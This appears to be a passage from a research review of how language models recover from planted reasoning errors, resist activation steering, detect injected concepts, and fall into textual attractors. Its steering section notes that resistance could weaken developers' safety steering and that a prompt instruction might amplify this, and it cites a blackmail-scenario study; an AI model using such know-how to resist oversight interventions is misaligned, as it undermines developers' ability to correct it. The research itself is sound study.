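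Changing the units lowers accuracy partly because of how answers are scored. The altered step is still correct but uses a different unit, such as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Many of the questions don't specify a unit, so a model that continues in seconds may be marked wrong for an equivalent answer.

A more important reason for caution about the newest models is that two of them apparently treated the text containing the error as something they had received. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also referred to an error in "the partial solution". In Tsui's terms, they were correcting a user's error, which models do much more readily than correcting their own. The figures for GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are therefore weak evidence of how these models handle a mistake in the middle of their own reasoning.

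### Recovering without correcting

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to measure how often models that reach the right answer after a planted error have bypassed the error and how often they have corrected it. They took a model's reasoning on problems it had solved, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Another model, Claude Haiku, then judged whether each continuation bypassed the error, corrected it explicitly or propagated it to a wrong answer.

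The experiments used GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The first three columns of figures are for Gemma-2-9B, and the last two are for Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Dataset | Bypass | Correction | Propagation | Propagation, Llama | Propagation, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
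| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On the easy problems, Gemma nearly always got the right answer and almost never corrected anything. On the hard ones, it followed the error in two cases out of five. Testing only on GSM8K and checking only final answers would therefore lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the model is excellent at correcting errors.

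The datasets also differ in the kind of error that Jia and Mu planted, so they ran further tests to separate its effect from that of difficulty. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5 percent on the multi-step arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. Planting false statements instead of wrong numbers on GSM8K raised the rate only to 6.5 percent. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of what the regression could explain and the type of error for 0.8 percent. The size of the numerical change hardly mattered. As in von Recum's experiment, early errors did more harm. Errors planted a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for errors planted three quarters of the way through.

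The reasoning model propagated fewer errors than the other two models on the harder datasets, although it solved only 20.2 percent of BIG-Bench Hard to begin with. Jia and Mu attribute this lower propagation to its training. However, they altered the steps it wrote after its thinking phase, so the model could have taken the correct result from its original thinking if that was still in the context.

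### Why the judge's instructions mattered

Whether a continuation was labeled bypass or correction depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. When Jia and Mu had 15,336 recovered continuations judged again under four prompts, the share labeled bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent.

Such a range is possible because many recoveries fall between the clear cases. Suppose the planted step is a claim that option B is obviously right. The model then discusses all four options, gives a reason against B and picks C. One judge may accept this written rejection of the false claim as a correction, but a stricter judge will call it a bypass because the model never wrote that an earlier step was wrong.

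Jia and Mu also asked two people to label 500 continuations. The two labelers agreed with each other 97.4 percent of the time, and they classed many of the supposed corrections as bypass. Of the four prompts, the one whose labels best matched theirs also had the highest bypass share, 89.2 percent. Explicit correction is therefore probably rarer than the table suggests.

The propagation figures depend on the scoring but not on the prompt, since a wrong answer is wrong under any prompt. The scoring sometimes missed right answers in BIG-Bench Hard when they were words or letters. In a random part of the human-labelled sample, propagation on that dataset was 24 percent, compared with 44 percent under the original labels. It was 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the datasets stays the same.

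### How much of the right answer is left

Jia and Mu's results for Gemma on GSM8K are hard to reconcile with those of Silver and colleagues. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters reached the right answer in 96 percent of cases in the first study, while the larger 27-billion-parameter version did so in 12 percent in the second. Selecting problems that the model had already solved can't explain this difference, because the larger model solves 91 percent of the problems when no error is planted.

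A likely explanation is how the errors were made. Jia and Mu change a number or an operator in one step. If "3 × 14 = 42" becomes "8 × 14 = 42", the next step can still use the correct 42, so the change doesn't affect the result. In Silver's overtime example, everything calculated from the wrong rate is consistent with it, and only the question contradicts them. It is unclear how many of Jia and Mu's alterations left the correct result in place, but if many did, a high bypass rate would be unsurprising.

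*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how strongly an answer line left in the chain of thought can influence a model. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 95 percent and one with 8 billion scored 98.7 percent when corrupted reasoning was followed by a correct answer line. When correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer line, they scored 40 and 35.3 percent. Models of this size largely copied the stated answer, so a study that corrupts the reasoning steps but leaves the answer line intact will find high robustness that doesn't come from reasoning.

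### Planted errors and natural ones

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters that planted text may be something the model would never have written. The researchers had models reason about a scenario where blackmail was an option, and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Macar and colleagues warn that foreign text can trigger error correction and so make reasoning look less influential than it is. Their main tests concern decisions, but if the same holds for calculations, studies with planted errors overstate how well models recover from their own errors.

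Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted simple slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning. In three R1-Distill models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the reasoning on GSM8K problems then often ended with a wrong result, but the answer the model wrote afterwards was right in 55 to 78 percent of all cases. Explicit corrections made up less than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B recovered explicitly in 42.7 percent of cases, and in 81.9 percent on harder competition problems.

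Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as hidden error detection. The effect persisted when they hid the question, so they argue that the models were not just solving the problem again from the start. But the 3 and the 4 were still in the reasoning, and a model that adds them again while writing its answer gets 7 by bypass, without having detected the error.

Silent recovery was much rarer without planted errors. The 8-billion-parameter model's own reasoning ended with a wrong result on 17.5 percent of GSM8K problems, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, since planted errors can occur in easy problems while natural errors are concentrated in hard ones. Tsui's results have the same pattern, though. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made but attributed them to the user, the models caught only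 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) had Qwen3-4B continue from its own failed attempts at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The study cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the attempts the paper displays, the success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The early successes may not be recoveries, because the model may not have made the mistake yet. The low rates after the drop are more informative because they show that the model seldom recovered once the decisive error was in the text, even with 16 tries.

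*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports the same result when the first three quarters of a solution are kept and the model regenerates the rest. If the original solution was right, the model often reached the same answer again. If it was wrong, the model usually continued with similar wrong reasoning and sometimes reached a different wrong answer.

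## Recovery under continuous activation steering

Activation steering can disturb a model at every token it generates, whereas planting an error in its chain of thought changes the text only once. If a model returns to its task while still being steered, the reason can't be that the disturbance ended. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B occasionally recovers in this way. They call this endogenous steering resistance because the recovery comes from the model itself.

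### A probability question and body positions

McKenzie and colleagues report a run in which the user asked a model to explain how to calculate probability. While the model answered, a program steered its activations by adding the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature for lists of human body positions. The model wrote that the method depends on "the position of the body" and gave instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count each "zap". After a paragraph about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and described real methods. The steering continued throughout and probably still had some effect, since the corrected answer contains a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

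The experiment used 38 questions of this kind, on topics from fractions to folding a fitted sheet. For each question, McKenzie and colleagues excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers. They also excluded abstract features, which make it harder to tell when an answer has gone off topic.

Weak steering has almost no effect and strong steering produces gibberish, so a search procedure adjusted the strength separately for each feature until the model's first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. Without steering, answers averaged 91.

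Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt. It counted a new attempt only where the response used explicit language such as "let me try again". In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. A response counts as a successful recovery if the last attempt scores higher than the first, even if the last attempt is still a poor answer.

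Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each recovered in less than 1 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's advantage could come from its size, architecture or training. Without steering, no model made more than one attempt in any of 7,892 responses.

The 3.8 percent probably understates how often the model recovers once it has gone off topic. First attempts tended to be either mostly fine or completely derailed, so an average score near 30 means some responses had nothing to recover from. The judge also doesn't count silent recoveries, where the model returns to the topic without saying so, and these were common after planted errors. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judging method to catch them, but it scored many responses highly when a human rater saw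 little recovery.

The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with vectors computed from random Wikipedia article titles, the model recovered in 3.6 percent of 278 responses. Recoveries were most frequent at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level and became rarer at weaker or stronger settings.

### More attempts but not better ones

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to make recovery more or less frequent. The last column below shows what share of the responses with several attempts ended in a successful recovery.

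| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Several attempts | Successful recovery | Success when it tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 associated features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Random features ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The instruction told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, the model made new attempts about four times as often, but they still succeeded only about half the time.

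To find the 26 features, McKenzie and colleagues paired the model's normal answers with the wrong questions and looked for features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Ablating these features reduced the share of responses with several attempts by 25 percent. Ablating random features with similar activity did not, so the effect is specific to the chosen set.

However, the 26 features are not simply detectors of off-topic text. Eight of them were less active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, ablating only those eight reduced recoveries about as much as ablating only the other 18. This test had few successes, about 12 in 239 responses before ablation and 7 or 8 afterwards.

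Fine-tuning also increased the number of recovery attempts but not their success rate. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of a model going off topic, admitting it and starting again. They trained only on the part from the admission onwards, so that the model would not learn to go off topic. Successful recoveries rose from 0.4 to 18.3 percent of responses, entirely because the model made more attempts. The training did not include steering, so the model may have learned how to word a correction but not how to resist steering. Alternatively, the continuing steering may limit how good any second attempt can be.

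### What triggers the restart

The model could restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations or because it reads its own strange text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered responses, placed them at the start of Llama-3.3-70B's reply, and let it continue without steering. The model explicitly corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening. With steering on, it did so in only 2 to 3 percent of responses to the same questions. (This is less than 7.4 percent because the test needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.)

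Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even when nothing is disturbing the activations. In this respect, restarting resembles recovery from a planted error. Steering makes restarts rarer and less effective. About 95 percent of corrections improved the answer without steering, compared with about 50 percent with it. The steered model might also use an internal warning signal, but the restarts don't require one. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers that never needed correcting, which could reflect such a signal or just the off-topic text.

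### Staying on topic afterwards

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering keeps pushing the model away. The text is again part of the explanation, since a few sentences about probability make more of them likely. McKenzie and colleagues measured this effect in 447 episodes of recovery, using a different relevance score from the one above. Steered text with no prepared opening scored 8.7. When they first gave the model an on-topic opening the same length as the passage it had written after its correction, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

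On-topic text accounts for about half the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an admitted mistake may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or that self-correction may activate mechanisms in the model that oppose the steering.

Selection may also explain some of the difference. Recovery episodes are by definition runs in which a later attempt did better, whereas the continuations from prepared openings include failures. Cutting each run just after the "wait" and sampling several new continuations under steering would give a fairer comparison.

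### Whether models can detect an injected concept

Text alone can trigger a restart, but models may also be able to detect a disturbance directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as dust or poetry. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

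The order matters because a model can also infer an injection from its own words. In one response that Lindsey counts as a failure, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. The restart in the probability example could have happened the same way.

Later studies found that open models could detect injected concepts, often without identifying them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple".

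Models may also carry a signal that their answers don't show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped steering and asked whether there had been an injection, so the injection could affect the answer only through the cached keys and values. It raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access such traces, the probability was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without. The signal was strong in later layers, but the last few layers weakened it.

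Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that resisted steering. The model distinguished trials with injection from those without it at 75.2 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent, but the same document lowered its accuracy to 37.9 percent.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this suppression in Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to many kinds of injected vectors and inhibit other features that produce a default answer of "no". Removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the rate of false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent.

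### What a detection report means

A model can answer "yes" for simpler reasons than introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B to a general shift towards "yes", which also appeared on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise an objection that also applies to larger models. They left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when "manipulated text" was an available answer, the models failed to distinguish altered text from altered activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that someone has changed their activations.

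Even correctly locating a disturbance may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations on one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. In an untrained network, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. Early in the model's training, the classifier's accuracy reached 98.3 percent, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

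A general sense that something is wrong could be enough for error correction, because a model can check its work without knowing what caused an error. But these experiments ask the model directly about a disturbance, usually when it has no other task. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, had Gemma-3-27B describe an image at the same time. The model detected and correctly named an injected concept in 34.7 percent of trials with a blank image, but in only 2.7 percent when the image showed an unrelated object. A model answering a probability question may also be less likely to detect steering.

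Injecting a concept into a model's activations can also keep the model from recognizing an error. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Llama-3.3-70B may correct off-topic text less often under steering for a similar reason, since the vector that produces the text could also make it seem appropriate to the model.

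### Resistance to attackers and to safety measures

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, and that the instruction to watch for drift would be an easy way to strengthen it. But resistance could also weaken steering that developers use for safety, for example to make a model more truthful, because the model can't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

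Either effect would be small at a rate of 3.8 percent. The experiments also used only harmless topics, so they don't show whether models resist steering towards harmful content or towards honesty. If they do, a user could weaken the developer's safety steering by adding the instruction to a prompt.

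## Divergence and attractors in generated text

Two runs can differ in almost every word and still reach the same answer. If a model solves the bottle problem twice, one run may multiply at once while the other counts crate by crate, and both can arrive at 22 bottles. Compared token by token, the runs diverge at the first differing word and never converge again, even though their answers match.

Some very simple rules combine divergence and confinement in a similar way. Start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

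$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t).$$

Two sequences that start a millionth apart usually have nothing in common after about 20 steps, because the gap between them doubles on average with each step. But both stay between 0 and 1, and in the long run almost every sequence spends a third of its steps below 0.25. Researchers have measured divergence in generated text fairly well. The evidence that generated text also stays within a limited range is weaker, and much of it depends on how researchers compare texts.

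### How nearby runs split

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) gave the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B long-form prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random change with a length of about 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for its tokens, and then generated text by greedy decoding, without random sampling.

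In about 90 percent of the pairs Jaca and colleagues compared, both runs at first wrote identical text. Their internal vectors differed slightly, and this difference sometimes shrank, which gives a negative finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Then the runs chose different tokens, and the distance between them quickly rose to its maximum. Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, so the researchers also counted the tokens until the texts first differed.

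To find out what carries the change forward, they limited attention to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of one token, the change could not spread and the runs never split. With very short windows, the runs split almost immediately. With medium windows, the runs produced identical text until the altered prompt had left the window, and after that nothing could separate them. With long windows, the runs split again, but later. Vitenko had found that alterations acting only through the cached keys and values barely change the probabilities of later tokens. In a long greedy run, even a change that small is enough to alter which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

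Jaca and colleagues also calculated how much each part of the network stretches a very small change. In every layer, the attention block and the feed-forward block each stretch a change that points in their most sensitive direction. Normalization counteracts this by removing the part of a change that only lengthens or shortens the vector and dividing the rest by the vector's size. If earlier layers have made the vector twice as long, the change that reaches the next block is half as large. Meanwhile, the residual stream carries the original change past the block.

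Over the whole network, a small change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Its size in the middle layers was proportional to its initial size. Giglemiani and colleagues likewise found that activation plateaus are sloped, not flat, so neither result suggests a threshold below which the layers remove a change completely.

Even if every layer stretches some direction, the stretches may not compound, because each layer may stretch a different one. Farid tested this in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model with public checkpoints from its training, by dividing the logarithm of the whole network's largest stretch by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. This ratio would be 1 if each layer's most stretched direction were also the next layer's. It fell from 0.52 before training to 0.22 afterwards. Training made the single layers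 much more sensitive, but the logarithm for the whole network, divided by the number of layers, rose only from 0.45 to 0.58. At 0.58, the worst-case change can still grow about a thousandfold over 12 layers. These figures come from eight prompts with contexts of 16 tokens.

### Rounding is enough

The changes Jaca and colleagues made were about as small as rounding errors. Their model ran in a 16-bit number format that rounds numbers between 0.5 and 1 to multiples of about 0.0005. Anything that alters the rounding might therefore make two runs diverge in the same way.

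The order in which numbers are added can change the rounded sum. In the 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Graphics processors add up thousands of numbers for each activation, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. Jaca and colleagues cite work by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) in which such rounding differences led to different outputs. The same prompt can therefore produce different text even at a temperature of zero.

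Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured the effect in a simplified loop. Instead of drawing a token, the program feeds the model the average of all token embeddings $e_v$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_v p_v(x_t)\, e_v.$$

The model's input is always the same fixed prompt followed by this average, with no other history. Depending on the temperature and a steering vector, the loop either settles into repeating text or keeps changing without a detectable period.

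Jones ran such loops twice in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing only how the program grouped requests into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The calculations used 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. At an exponent of 0.1 per step, an error in the sixteenth digit reaches size one after about 370 steps, so extra digits only delay the divergence. The periodic loops mostly shrank the rounding errors, so they are restoring dynamics in the strict sense, although the text they restore is repetitive.

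The derivative of this loop, which helps explain when errors grow, is the product of the network's sensitivity and the covariance of the embeddings under the next-token distribution, divided by the temperature. If only two tokens are likely, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the covariance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99 percent. Small errors therefore grow mainly where the top tokens have similar probabilities. Similarly, a small change can make an ordinary greedy run diverge where two tokens are nearly tied.

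### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Chaos normally means that a deterministic system stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and separates nearby trajectories exponentially (a positive Lyapunov exponent). Ordinary text generation fits this definition poorly. Farid describes it as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state is the whole context $s_n$, and each step draws a token and appends it:

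$$y_{n+1} \sim \text{softmax}(z(s_n)/T), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1}).$$

At any temperature above zero, two runs from the same context can separate by chance. This separation is not evidence of chaos, because the runs started with no difference between them. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the context still grows, so the run never returns to an earlier state.

If the software clips the context to a fixed length, the number of possible contexts is finite, and a greedy run must eventually repeat itself exactly. This objection to calling the run chaotic matters little in practice, because the vocabulary and 3,096-token window that Jaca and colleagues used allow about $10^{16{,}000}$ possible contexts. People also call simulated weather chaotic, although the computer that simulates it has finitely many states.

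A stronger objection is that the distance between two greedy runs stayed small and then jumped when a token changed, rather than growing smoothly. Jaca and colleagues say that the Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete, and Farid lists the exponent of text generation as an open problem. The finding that trajectories stay bounded is also less informative than it sounds, because normalization keeps the vectors bounded whatever the model writes. Jaca and colleagues do report other signs of chaos, including fractal-like structure in the last layer's states, but sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted that structure.

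The terms "chaos" and "attractor" have a firmer basis in the simplified loop that Jones studied, where the state is a vector of fixed size, the rule never changes, and changes to the state can be as small as the number format allows. In a scan over temperature and steering strength, 30 percent of the settings were chaotic by a test that required a positive exponent and no period up to 32. In a random sample of these, 74 percent stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. Jones also proved, with calculations that track all rounding errors, that some of the periodic cycles attract nearby states.

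For ordinary generation, "sensitive to small changes" describes the evidence better than "chaotic". The first phrase means that two runs will probably differ in wording, but not necessarily in anything else.

### Repetition loops

The simplest candidate for an attractor in ordinary text is a phrase that the model repeats over and over. Farid derives how hard it is to leave such a loop. Suppose the loop consists of $k$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_k$. At position $i$, every other token $y$ trails the repeated one by a score difference, the logit gap

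$$\Delta_i(y) = z_i(a_i) - z_i(y).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_i(a_i)/T}$ gives the probability that the program draws the repeated token again:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{y \neq a_i} e^{-\Delta_i(y)/T}}.$$

The run completes another cycle only if this happens at all $k$ positions, so the probability of escaping during the cycle is

$$r = 1 - p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k.$$

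At low temperatures, $r$ depends mainly on the smallest gap and is about $m\,e^{-\Delta_{\min}/T}$, where $m$ is the number of exits with that gap. The Arrhenius law, which describes how often molecules cross an energy barrier, has the same form. With a gap of 2 and a single competitor, the run escapes in 12 percent of cycles at a temperature of 1, in 1.8 percent at 0.5 and in 0.03 percent at 0.25.

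Farid tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In each model, greedy decoding ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts, and the median loop was 22 or 23 tokens long. The escape probability changed with temperature as predicted. From that change alone, Farid could recover the smallest gap with a median error of about 6 or 7 percent.

Each copy of the phrase in the context makes the next more probable, so the model becomes less likely to stop repeating it as the copies accumulate. Farid credits this finding to earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2022). The table below gives median gaps for GPT-2, and its last column applies the formula at a temperature of 0.5 with one competitor.

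| Cycle | Smallest gap | Escape during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% |

In most of the measured loops, the gap Δ levelled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2, because the model's internal states also settled into a repeating pattern. A run in such a loop eventually leaves, whereas some runs would never leave if the gap kept growing by a fixed amount per cycle, because the escape probabilities would shrink too fast. With a single competitor, the expected wait is around $e^{\Delta/T}$ cycles, where T is the temperature. For a gap of 4.2, that is about 4,400 cycles at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.2 million at 0.3. A run much shorter than the expected wait will probably end while still in the loop.

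Top-p sampling, a common sampling rule, can make a near-permanent trap permanent. It keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$, and discards the rest. With a gap of 4.2, a temperature of 1 and one competing token, the repeated token has a probability of 98.5 percent. If $p$ is 0.95, the program discards the competing token, so the escape probability is exactly zero.

Attractors are deeper in larger models, at least up to one billion parameters. Across the Pythia family, the median final gap rose from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion. Raising the temperature frees a run from loops but can make the text incoherent. In 200-token continuations by GPT-2, loops disappeared at temperatures of 0.9 and above, but above about 0.88 more than half the texts were incoherent by Farid's measure.

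Farid also tried to push GPT-2 out of its loops. When the program detected a loop, it went back to the loop's first token and sampled again from there. At a temperature of 0.5, this removed every exact loop, but 91 percent of the texts still repeated themselves more than nearly all human text does. The attractor apparently includes repetitive text beyond the exact loop.

Farid tested the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B on 18 grade-school math problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. At a temperature of 0.2, no run repeated itself exactly, but the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 runs hit the limit. It reached the answer in 28 percent of runs at that temperature and in 61 percent at 0.6. With so few problems, the size of the difference is uncertain.

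### Loops of whole texts

A program can also feed a model's complete answer back as the input for the next round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with requests to paraphrase, and Farid reports that even with random sampling, the texts settled into two-step cycles, where every second version is nearly the same. This may be because the instruction requires a change and the easiest change is often to undo the last one, so that "big" becomes "large" and then "big" again.

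*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared two 50-round loops using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. In the other, it was told to write a one-sentence summary and then an abstract negation of the main idea.

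To compare the sentences, Tacheny used a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Tacheny then corrected the similarity scores using human judgements, on a scale up to 1. In the rewriting loop, consecutive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory. The same model can therefore behave either way, depending on the instruction.

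Neither loop showed a cycle between separate clusters. This does not contradict the paraphrasing result, because a text that alternates between "big" and "large" has almost the same embedding each time and would stay in one cluster. The number of clusters also depended on the threshold. The rewriting loop had five with a strict threshold, two with a medium one and one with a loose one.

It is less clear that the rewriting loop has an attractor. The instruction tells the model to preserve the meaning, so versions that stay similar may only show that the model follows instructions. Suppose someone replaced the music sentence at round 25 with one about train timetables. A model that follows the instruction would keep rewriting the timetable sentence, and although the wording might converge, the content would never return to music. The experiment doesn't show that even the wording converges,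 because Tacheny used only one starting version of the sentence and would have needed several.

### Debates between models

In a conversation between two models, each reply becomes part of the other model's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and a four-day working week, for 20 turns each. One model argued for a proposal and the other against it. Some debates were between copies of the same model, which Ko and Geiping call self-play, and others were between different models.

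One study of language-model debates converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect style and approach more than subject. In self-play, all models started from the same opening message, but their replies diverged over the turns, and each model's final replies tended to lie in their own region. Repeating selected debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, as did replacing the opposing roles with neutral ones.

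To measure how separate the regions are, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model. They divided this by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final replies from their centre. They interpret any score above 1 as separation. All eight models scored above 1, and Gemini Flash had the highest score, 4.08.

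However, almost any two sets of points would pass. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $D^2$ is the squared distance between the two centres, the score works out as

$$S = 1 + \frac{D^2 + W_B}{W_A}.$$

The score can't fall below 1, and it is 2 for two identical regions. For Gemini Flash and its nearest rival, GPT-4o mini, the published figures are $W_A = 0.0719$, $W_B = 0.1431$ and $D^2 = 0.0784$. The two centres are 0.28 apart, while a typical final reply from Gemini Flash lies 0.27 from its own centre. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Sets this close in 384 dimensions can still be separable in some direction, so the regions may be distinct, but the score does not establish that they are.

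Another test supports a weak form of the claim. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the final replies by model gave a score of 0.066, which is small but far higher than the score from random labels. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032.

If each model had a single attractor, its debates on different topics should also become more alike over time. Ko and Geiping found this for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. For the other five models, the spread across topics grew between the start and the end, more than doubling for Claude Opus. They therefore describe the regions as broad basins rather than points.

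### Unequal pull

When two different models debated, their final replies usually ended up closer together than in self-play, by 23.6 percent on average. To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from model A's final self-play reply $s_A$ to model B's, $s_B$, on the same topic. They then measured how far along this line A's final reply $m_A$ lay after a debate with B:

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}.$$

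A value of 0 means a model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67, but it faced only one other model. In debates between Haiku and Nvidia's Nemotron, Nemotron's value was 0.54 higher than Haiku's. The two still ended only 4 percent closer together than in self-play, because both also moved in directions unrelated to the line between them.

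Some of this apparent pull would arise even if the models did not influence each other. The self-play reply $s_A$ appears in both differences in the formula. If it is unusual for model A, a more typical reply by A will tend to lie in the direction of B, as most replies would. Averaging several self-play runs per topic would reduce this bias. The bias does not easily explain the asymmetry, though, because Gemini Flash had the tightest end region and should be least affected by it, but moved twice as far as Haiku.

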